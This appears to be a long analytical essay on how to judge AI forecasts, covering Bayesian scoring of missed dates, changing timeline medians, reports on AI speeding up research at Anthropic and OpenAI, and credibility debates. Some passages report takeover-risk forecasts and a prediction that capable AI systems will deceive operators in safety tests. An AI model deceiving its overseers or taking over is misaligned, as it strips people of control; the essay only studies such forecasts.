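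The weak point in the argument is the word "eventually", which assumes what the patient disputes. Falk and colleagues discuss a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes is certain that a pearl is hidden in one of six plaster busts. Empty busts can't shake his belief, and each one makes him surer that the pearl is in the next. Someone who started out only 50% sure that the pearl was in any of the busts would grow more doubtful with each empty one. A doctor who is certain that some dose will kill is in Holmes's position, but his patient doesn't have to share that certainty.

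Suppose instead that, as with the desk with eight drawers, there is an 80% chance that the drug is lethal at one of eight equally likely dose levels and a 20% chance that it is harmless at all of them. After four safe doses, the patient is right that the drug looks less dangerous overall, since the chance that any of the eight levels is lethal has fallen from 80% to 67%. The doctor is also right, because the fifth dose is riskier than the first was.

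But this depends on how the doctor divided the probability among the doses at the start. If he gave the first dose a 60% chance of killing the patient and spread only 20% over the other seven, a patient who survives the first dose should be much calmer about the second, which now has about a 7% chance of being fatal. A forecaster who put most of the danger in 2027 can't then use the same argument to claim that 2028 is more dangerous than 2027 was.

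A common reply to Alexander is that a warning compatible with every outcome earns no trust, and Bayes' rule supports it. If the forecaster's theory makes each outcome exactly as likely as the rival theory does, no outcome changes how much we should believe her. Saying "maybe now" can therefore protect a reputation without improving it. The doctor could do better by giving a probability for each dose and naming a dose after which he would admit that the drug was probably safe, because he would then risk being shown wrong. If a forecaster gave 10% every year for twenty quiet years and the rival theory gave 1%, belief in her calibration should fall from 50% to about 13%, although no single year would lower it much.

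### "Wrong only about the timing"

Experts whose predictions have failed often say they were right about the event but too early. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock treats this as one of several standard defences experts use to avoid changing their minds. The defence is sometimes true, as with the Parkfield earthquake, which came twelve years after the forecast window closed. But until the event happens, people can't tell whether a forecast was early or mistaken.

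Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening in 2027. A listener starts out 40% confident that she is calibrated, 30% confident that the danger is real but slower, with a 10% chance each year, and 30% confident that there is hardly any danger, with a 1% chance each year. If 2027 passes without the event, the listener's confidence that she is calibrated falls to 7%. Confidence in the slower danger rises to 44%, so the forecaster can truthfully say that the miss has made her fallback position more likely. But confidence that there is hardly any danger rises to 49%. Because the miss barely separates these two views, someone who argues that only the timing was wrong needs other evidence, such as earlier steps in the forecast happening in the expected order but more slowly.

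A forecast that is wrong only about timing can also cause large losses. If a precaution costs 1 unit a year to prevent a loss of 20, and the disaster comes twenty years late, people who started when the forecaster told them to will have spent as much on precautions as the disaster would have cost. A two-year pause in AI development that ended just before the danger arrived could be entirely wasted unless people had used it to make something lasting. How much a timing error should count against a forecaster therefore depends partly on what she asked people to do.

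### Forecasts that nobody could live to confirm

Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". A forecaster who gives an ordinary hazard a 10% chance loses a little trust if nothing happens and gains much more if the hazard occurs, going from 50% to 91% in the earlier table. These changes balance out on average. A forecaster of human extinction can never gain that trust, because nobody would be left to see that she was right. Even if she is calibrated, people will only ever see her reputation fall.

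An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests that survival should count against the forecaster, even though anyone able to check her forecast must have survived. A prisoner who lives through a volley from fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. If Leslie is right, the ordinary calculation stands. Some people might instead conclude that survival should not count against her at all, since those checking the forecast would have survived whether or not she was right. The dispute hardly matters for a 10% claim, where trust in her stays at 50% if survival is ignored and falls to 48% if it counts. For a 90% claim, it falls to 9% if survival counts, so a forecaster who was nearly certain of extinction has a strong motive to prefer that survival be ignored.

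Listeners can check very little in an extinction forecast. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares P(doom), the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. Graunt found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone could repeat his sums from the same records. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, so listeners have to test the forecasts through predictions about developments that would come before it.

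Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the best-known pessimists fail this test. They complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The three have an interest in the answer, because they run an AI company and say critics accuse their work of endangering the world, but their demand for testable claims is fair.

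The demand applies to optimists too. An intermediate prediction can help a listener choose between two forecasters only if they disagree about it. If a pessimist and an optimist both give an 80% chance that AI will soon do most AI research, and it does, the listener has no new reason to trust one over the other on whether AI will kill people. Both gain credibility only relative to those who thought it impossible. But if the pessimist gives an 80% chance that more capable systems will deceive their operators more often in safety tests, and the optimist gives 20%, a listener who initially trusted them equally should become 80% confident in whichever forecaster turns out to be right. The listener could still doubt that a system that deceives people in a test could go on to overpower them, and testing that claim would require a separate prediction.

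## Which dates have AI forecasters given, and how have they held up?

AI researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1960s. Two founders of the field made early predictions. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither gave a probability, and both were wrong. The statistician I. J. Good was more cautious, writing in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not exist before the end of the century. He was wrong too, but he had allowed up to a 50% chance that it wouldn't, so his miss should count against him less than Simon's should count against Simon.

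Early researchers also misjudged which achievements would show that they were close to human-like intelligence. According to the magazine Prospect, they considered chess a good hallmark of it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. The climate catastrophes that Rode and Fischbeck catalogued were also predicted for about 20 years ahead on average. A forecast that far ahead sounds urgent, but its author may have retired before anyone can check it. Several of today's best-known AI forecasters, however, give dates only a year or two away.

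### Dates for a capability and dates for a disaster

Good predicted when an ultraintelligent machine would be built, but he gave no date for the danger it might pose. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many current warnings similarly give dates for what AI will be able to do but are less definite about the harm that could follow.

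As with the climate forecasts, an AI forecast can be wrong about capabilities but right about catastrophe, or the reverse. Most of the AI dates that have passed were for capabilities, so they are poor evidence for or against catastrophe.

### The AI Futures Project's changing medians

The *AI 2027* forecasters have published their median forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow each change, though not always for the same milestone. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is harder still, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses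 this last definition when it compares its AGI forecasts over time.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 |
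| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" during 2027 |
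| November 2026 | All authors of the update | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Only rows with the same milestone and forecaster are comparable. Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast of 2028 is for AGI, while his August 2026 forecast of November 2027 is for an Automated Coder, which he expects to come earlier. The closeness of the two dates therefore doesn't show that he hardly changed his mind. His median for an Automated Coder moved about two years earlier between the end of 2025 and August 2026. In April 2026, his AGI median also moved earlier by about a year and a half. The November range is close to his original forecast.

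The medians also don't show how unsure some of the forecasters were. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives ranges for the August forecasts. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which left a 10% chance that it would arrive later or never. If there were still no Automated Coder in 2031, Kokotajlo's forecast would have missed badly, but Lifland's would not.

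### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

The later dates at the end of 2025 came with a new forecasting model. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog attributed the change to more conservative estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In his reply, Kokotajlo corrected only the size of his own shift, which he said was from 2027 to 2029. He still thought *AI 2027* had the sequence of events basically right, but that reality would take about two years longer.

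In April 2026, the evidence for moving forecasts earlier came mostly from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues had thought this horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR improved its method and tested newer models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

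Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Dividing the task length by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his shift came from a judgement about what coding requires, which others could reasonably dispute, rather than from the measured trend. This estimate is rough because his full model doesn't assume a constant doubling time.

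The August update added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. He expected growth to be somewhat faster than exponential, and his overall median was six months earlier.

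The result depends heavily on the starting uplift, and the evidence for that varied widely. A METR study found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives May 2029 for a starting uplift of 1.2 and about September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

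### How the 2025 predictions scored

In August 2026 the group re-evaluated *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65% in its first grading, which covered 2025.

These percentages imply later dates for the whole scenario. It appeared in April 2025 and put its superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of that pace, the coder would arrive around March 2028. At 70–90%, the coder would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028, and superintelligence, which the scenario put in December 2027, between about March 2028 and January 2029. By this measure the scenario was too fast but not wildly wrong, and its authors' own median forecasts were closer.

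However, a constant percentage may be a poor guide, because progress in the scenario speeds up once AI starts to do the research. A forecaster could describe the slow early months well and still be wrong about whether progress will accelerate. The 2025 grades provide little information about that, which is why evidence of acceleration in late 2026 had such a large effect.

### METR's report on Anthropic

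Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the central result as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

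METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Staff said AI mostly assisted human researchers and seldom made advances on its own. METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within a year, though its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

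Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling would be such a large effect. Capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the required speed-up, or four to nine times. Because researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner, she estimates that labour would have to increase about ten times, though she is very uncertain of this figure.

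Anthropic staff informally reported a similar number, about 12. But in August, Kokotajlo had put the coding uplift at only 2, which would have grown to about 2.5 by early November on his assumptions. Either AI had become far more useful than he realised, or the doubling of progress has some other cause.

The AI Futures Project took the first view. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They extended the trend in several ways. Extrapolating "research taste", an AI's skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, gave a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027. Anthropic's data on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and staff estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched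 the 1.7-fold figure, the median was February 2027. Adding a slower figure for May 2026 made the median later.

These methods don't provide independent confirmation because several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's account of its own work, and an error in either source would affect every method that uses it. The group also warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling mistakes.

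Their previous model had given a less than 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The model may have underestimated the pace of progress, but the measurement may also be wrong. If a reader accepts the 4% and thinks a study like METR's would mistakenly report such an acceleration one time in ten, Bayes' rule gives only about a 29% chance that the acceleration is real. If such mistakes happen one time in fifty, the chance is 68%. Lifland and colleagues had good reason to doubt their model as well, but how far others should follow them depends on how reliable METR's evidence is.

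### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI and its analysis of bottlenecks, both crucial to a forecast for 2027. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

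The public figures leave much room for doubt. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. According to Mother Jones, one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs to stay on good terms with them.

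METR may be right about the pace, but it didn't find that a catastrophe was close. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but also said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Slower progress at OpenAI

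Less than two weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with much more detail about its own research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the main figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is an increase of about 17%, compared with the 90% METR had found at Anthropic.

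The comparison is indirect because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI's figure is set against an industry trend that had already sped up in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, that this difference explains most of the puzzle. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress showed no such jump until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later, and AI assistance contributed little.

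That explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 that METR gets when it includes other companies in its comparison, and METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025. METR's case that AI is now the main cause rests largely on evidence it can't publish. If Anthropic got a one-off benefit from new training methods, its progress should settle at the new rate, whereas if AI is increasingly speeding up the research, progress should keep accelerating through 2027.

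OpenAI's data on everyday work also suggest that its AI is useful but unreliable. Its coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's researchers say most of the main ideas behind its latest models still came from people.

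In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that the forecasts are far too fast. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On his reading, *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can handle by a factor of more than 100, and he found that the gap widened between June and October.

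But an 80% success rate is a demanding standard. The same OpenAI agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take a person several hours, and an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work if its answers are quick to check. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks are harder, the success rate understates progress. Naam has a strong case against treating test scores as a measure of real work, but his figures don't show how much faster the research as a whole is going.

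Perplexity data that OpenAI released later point towards faster progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower scores are better. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and have improved greatly since, which he reads as further evidence of acceleration. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph of these scores may be an artefact of the measurement. Perplexity also leaves out the effects of later training, and a better score doesn't show whether AI or people found the improvement.

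There is good evidence that Anthropic sped up and that AI helps researchers at both companies. The evidence that AI caused most of the speed-up is much weaker, and the evidence that the speed-up will compound through 2027 is weaker still. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 requires that last claim to be at least roughly true.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

Some AI forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress, which a list of expired dates would not show. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had reached that standard. Both forecasters had thought this unlikely, though the result favours Yudkowsky by about two to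 one.

The AI Futures Project also underestimated progress in coding, finding in early 2026 that progress over three to five months had exceeded its expectations. If METR's November estimate is correct, many other specialists' forecasts were also too slow. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

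These errors matter for judging the postponements of late 2025. If a forecaster moves a date two years later and progress then turns out faster than expected, the earlier date may have been closer to the truth. Nobody will know whether this is true of Kokotajlo's forecast until the milestones arrive or 2028 passes without them.

### Company claims that have come due

Company leaders have made some of the boldest capability forecasts. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, guessed that an AI smarter than any single person would probably exist by around the end of 2025. He gave no test for this, but around the end of 2025 even Kokotajlo, one of the more aggressive forecasters, thought AGI was about five years away, so Musk's claim failed on any ordinary reading.

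Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Whether he was right depends on whose code he meant and how much human editing he allowed. The prediction was wrong for the software industry as a whole, where people were still writing much of the code that September. The claim was also weaker than it sounded, because a company whose AI writes 90% of its code could still need engineers to decide what to write and to catch mistakes. An Automated Coder, as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it, would have to replace those engineers too.

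OpenAI says it met one of its deadlines. In autumn 2025, it set itself the goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had succeeded by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

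The November figures make that success harder to judge. An agent that completes only 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours can presumably finish some that take days, but few managers would call it reliable. Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on how often the system has to succeed, so outside evaluators would need to set a required success rate and test the system on new tasks. They could do the same for OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, ideally setting the rate before then.

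Another prediction can be checked at the end of 2026. Kokotajlo reported that some Anthropic employees expected to satisfactorily solve continual learning, the ability of an AI to keep learning from its work after training, that year. He thought they were probably wrong. A fair test would be whether a deployed model gets better at a job over several months without its developers retraining it.

### Dated dangers that are still open

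Several people have put a date on the danger itself. Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave some of the most specific numbers in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), where he spoke as a private citizen.

| Forecaster | Event and deadline | Probability | Condition | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence by November 2027 | About 1 in 3 | Developers don't slow down | Whether any AI is much better than people at almost everything |
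| Christiano | AI takes over or disempowers humanity by November 2027 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None | A takeover would confirm the danger; a quiet year would be weak evidence against it |
| Christiano | A disaster kills very large numbers of people, or the government is overthrown, by about May 2027 | "a reasonable chance" | None stated | The event would be obvious, but its absence can't refute a claim without a number |
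| Hubinger | AI wipes out humanity by September 2036 | More than 10% | None reported | Nobody could confirm it; survival would be weak evidence against it |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone by the end of the decade | None ("could") | None | An anonymous survey could test whether AI developers believe it, as he says |

According to the headline of Patel's interview, we "could be 12 months away" from AI that can overthrow the government. The one-in-three figure behind it is the chance that AI will be able to do this, not that it will. Christiano's estimate for a takeover is lower, at 10%, though he thinks the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. The 10% can't be divided by one-third to get a 30% chance that superintelligence would take over, because only the one-third is conditional on nobody slowing down.

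A quiet 2027 would not refute any of these claims. If developers don't slow down and no superintelligence exists in November 2027, the earlier listener, who thought Christiano equally likely to be a calibrated forecaster or an alarmist, should lower their belief that he is calibrated from 50% to about 40%. The absence of a takeover alone would lower it only to about 48%, and it wouldn't be a separate miss, because the takeover he fears depends on superintelligence arriving.

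Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic head of alignment who publicly supported Coxon, gave a longer deadline, so his forecast will take longer to test. Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Hinton could consider 10% reasonable even if his own estimate was 5% or 20%, so Hubinger's forecast should not be scored as Hinton's.

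Mother Jones adds that most people who worry about AI takeover still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Christiano's warning about the next six months is unusual even among people who share his fears. If nothing extreme has happened by the end of May 2027, most of them won't be surprised, and neither will Christiano if his "reasonable chance" was well below half.

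## Have missed or moved dates cost AI warnings their credibility?

The best-known deadlines for dangerous AI have not passed yet, so nobody has been able to measure how people react when one does. But the AI Futures Project publicly moved its dates in late 2025, and critics said the move had discredited it. Surveys and experiments are better evidence of what the wider public thinks than these critics' statements, but the researchers who ran them were mostly studying something other than trust.

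### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025, Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and that he now told people to expect AGI "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers they could rest more easily. He complained that the United States had built its national policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

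Marcus didn't trust the scenario to begin with. He called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, so the new dates only confirmed his opinion. Krishnan's reaction would matter more, because he advises a government that the warning was meant to reach. But Marcus is a critic describing someone else's mood, and he doesn't establish that Krishnan ever believed in 2027. An official who already disliked AI regulation would gain an argument against it when the forecast slipped, without losing any trust in the forecast. This would be a cry-wolf effect only if Krishnan took the forecast seriously at first and then trusted later warnings less because the dates changed.

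Marcus also claimed that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. They agreed on very little, since a median of around 2030 means roughly even odds by then. Marcus made a much more confident dated prediction, writing that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project again gave AGI a substantial chance of arriving within that term. If it does, Marcus should lose more credibility than Kokotajlo did by revising his median.

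Newspapers made the forecasts appear to slip more than they had. According to the AI Futures Project, several compared Kokotajlo's old modal year with newer medians and also reported Lifland's results as Kokotajlo's. The website for the group's new model had displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, with a note on the page to that effect. A reader who made both mistakes could think the AGI date had moved from 2027 to about 2035, when Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years.

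*AI 2027* disclosed its uncertainty. A commenter in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* points to the first footnote on the scenario's front page, which said that the authors' medians were somewhat later than the story's dates. But few people who see a headline about the end of humanity read the footnotes, so forecasters can lose credibility over a claim they never made. A correction helps only if it reaches the people who believed the original report.

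### Worried people expected a cost

Some people who fear AI also thought the title was a mistake. Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that it was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet", in a comment on his own post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He had not objected when the scenario came out, because he didn't expect an objection to have any effect.

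A member of the scenario's team replied that they would probably have changed the title if he had complained before publication. The team had interviewed him for advice early in the project, and this member had for a while preferred the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Another participant thought the title hardly mattered. He or she argued that nobody would fault the team for naming 2027 if AI had plainly stopped being a normal technology by the end of that year, and that otherwise the team would have been faulted even if the title had been "AI 2029".

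That is a good argument about the extreme outcomes, but the most likely result may be somewhere in between. If AI does much of the research at a few companies by the end of 2027 and most people's lives have barely changed, critics can use the year in the title as an easy test, and the scenario will fail it. A title without a year would have made them discuss the scenario's claims instead, but it would probably also have attracted fewer readers.

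A third participant said that anyone who honestly expects AGI that soon should say so loudly, partly so that they can "stand corrected when it doesn't happen". On this view, being honest about the forecast is worth the loss of credibility if it fails.

Avoiding dates did not protect Yudkowsky from similar criticism. In the same thread, a participant recalled that Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 Yudkowsky had also written that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". The participant calculated that this implied a median date of late 2028 for human extinction. Yudkowsky maintained that he had said he didn't know when AI would arrive, only that other people's dates were too late. But people who want a date will infer one from a forecaster's jokes and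 bets if they are given nothing better.

Others worried that everyone who warns about AI would lose credibility together. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* feared that the whole AI risk movement could lose credibility, and deserve to, if today's language models prove not to be the danger, even though the real danger might come five or fifteen years later. Someone replied that it would help if a prominent person publicly predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone but gave late dates, because that person would still be credible after an uneventful 2027. The person replying also doubted that credibility works this way, since it often doesn't seem to in other fields.

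A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* also expected "some credibility costs" from predicting AGI too soon, but argued that even a 10% chance of AGI from current methods would justify the work people are doing to prepare for it.

That argument resembles the older case for preparing, which Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in an essay posted on the same forum under the title *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*. Before ChatGPT, having "short timelines" meant thinking that very advanced AI might arrive in 10 or 20 years, and that preparations could take just as long. An uneventful 2027 would hardly affect that case, but it is vulnerable if the public hears it only from people who also named 2027.

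These writers are all predicting how other people will react, and they know the AI safety community much better than they know the public. They might be right, but none of them reports having asked anyone outside that community.

### Attention after years of warnings

The response to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 suggests that earlier warnings had not worn the public out. The resignation set off a frenzied debate and a political scramble, as Prospect reports with some puzzlement, even though his claims were old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking had repeated similar warnings for years, and Yudkowsky and Soares had published theirs in 2025.

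This counts against a strong form of warning fatigue, in which people stop listening altogether. It is weaker evidence about trust. Coxon was a new voice from inside a leading company, and he had given up his job. Prospect also suggests that he was the final straw after a period of growing unease about AI. Any of these could have drawn attention from people who had learned to distrust earlier forecasters.

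People also pay attention to claims they don't believe. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones wrote several hundred words rejecting Coxon's warning. He says the public no longer knows what to believe, but offers no data. A count of articles or television interviews would count Jones the same as Coxon's supporters.

Jones's list of past failures is also a weak basis for a charge of crying wolf. He cites Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years, Elon Musk's hope of putting a man on Mars within ten, and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, a virtual world for work and play. All three were promises of success. The main AI warning he mentions is a May 2023 statement by industry leaders that called AI an extinction risk but gave no date. Hinton said that year that he expected AI smarter than people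 within 5 to 20 years, a range that runs until 2043.

Prominent predictions of an AI catastrophe by a date that has already passed are hard to find. People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf often point instead to a proposed law that now looks too strict. But even a small chance of disaster can justify a strict rule. The fairer criticism is that undated warnings earn little trust because they can never be proved wrong.

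Journalists can also create failed predictions by accident. The Irish Times wrote that an Anthropic "whistleblower" had forecast a more than 10% chance of all humans being killed by 2030. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger made that forecast, which combines Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's probability. If humanity survives to 2031, readers may still remember it as a failed prediction.

Even officials who believe part of a warning may not react as intended. In a 2026 essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to national survival. He thinks this may partly explain why the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones.

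In the same essay, Marcus warns that too many false alarms may lead people to ignore the danger when real AGI arrives. He therefore blames today's warnings both for being too persuasive and for making later ones less so. Both could be true, because an official can accept that AI will soon be powerful yet ignore the plea to slow down. But if Marcus is right about Hegseth, the government still believed AI was important months after *AI 2027* had supposedly been discredited.

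### What surveys have measured

Surveys of the public mostly cover how worried people are and when they expect advanced AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports results from a repeated, nationally representative US survey. People saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021 and expected sentient AI sooner, and support for slowing down advanced AI was widespread. Concern therefore rose as public warnings became much more frequent. But ChatGPT also appeared in late 2022, and using it may have changed people's minds more than any warning did.

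The evidence conflicts on whether the public expects advanced AI earlier or later than experts do. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which uses data from the same US survey project, found that the public expected it sooner than expert surveys and prediction markets suggested. But many of the 1,026 Swedes surveyed in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) thought human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligence were more than 20 years away.

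A 2026 panel also found that the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. Their near-term forecasts were similar, with all three groups expecting AI to complete tasks of between three and four hours at the same success rate by the end of 2026.

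These researchers asked different people, in different countries, about different milestones, so their results don't show that the public once expected AGI soon and lost faith after the dates moved. Someone could easily expect a machine with feelings before one that can reliably do a full day of programming.

Still, the later surveys suggest that many people never accepted 2027, so a move to 2030 would not make them feel deceived. In an extreme example from a reader of Toner's essay, a room of computational physicists laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes". A forecaster can't lose much credibility with that audience by missing a date, although a miss could make them harder to win over later.

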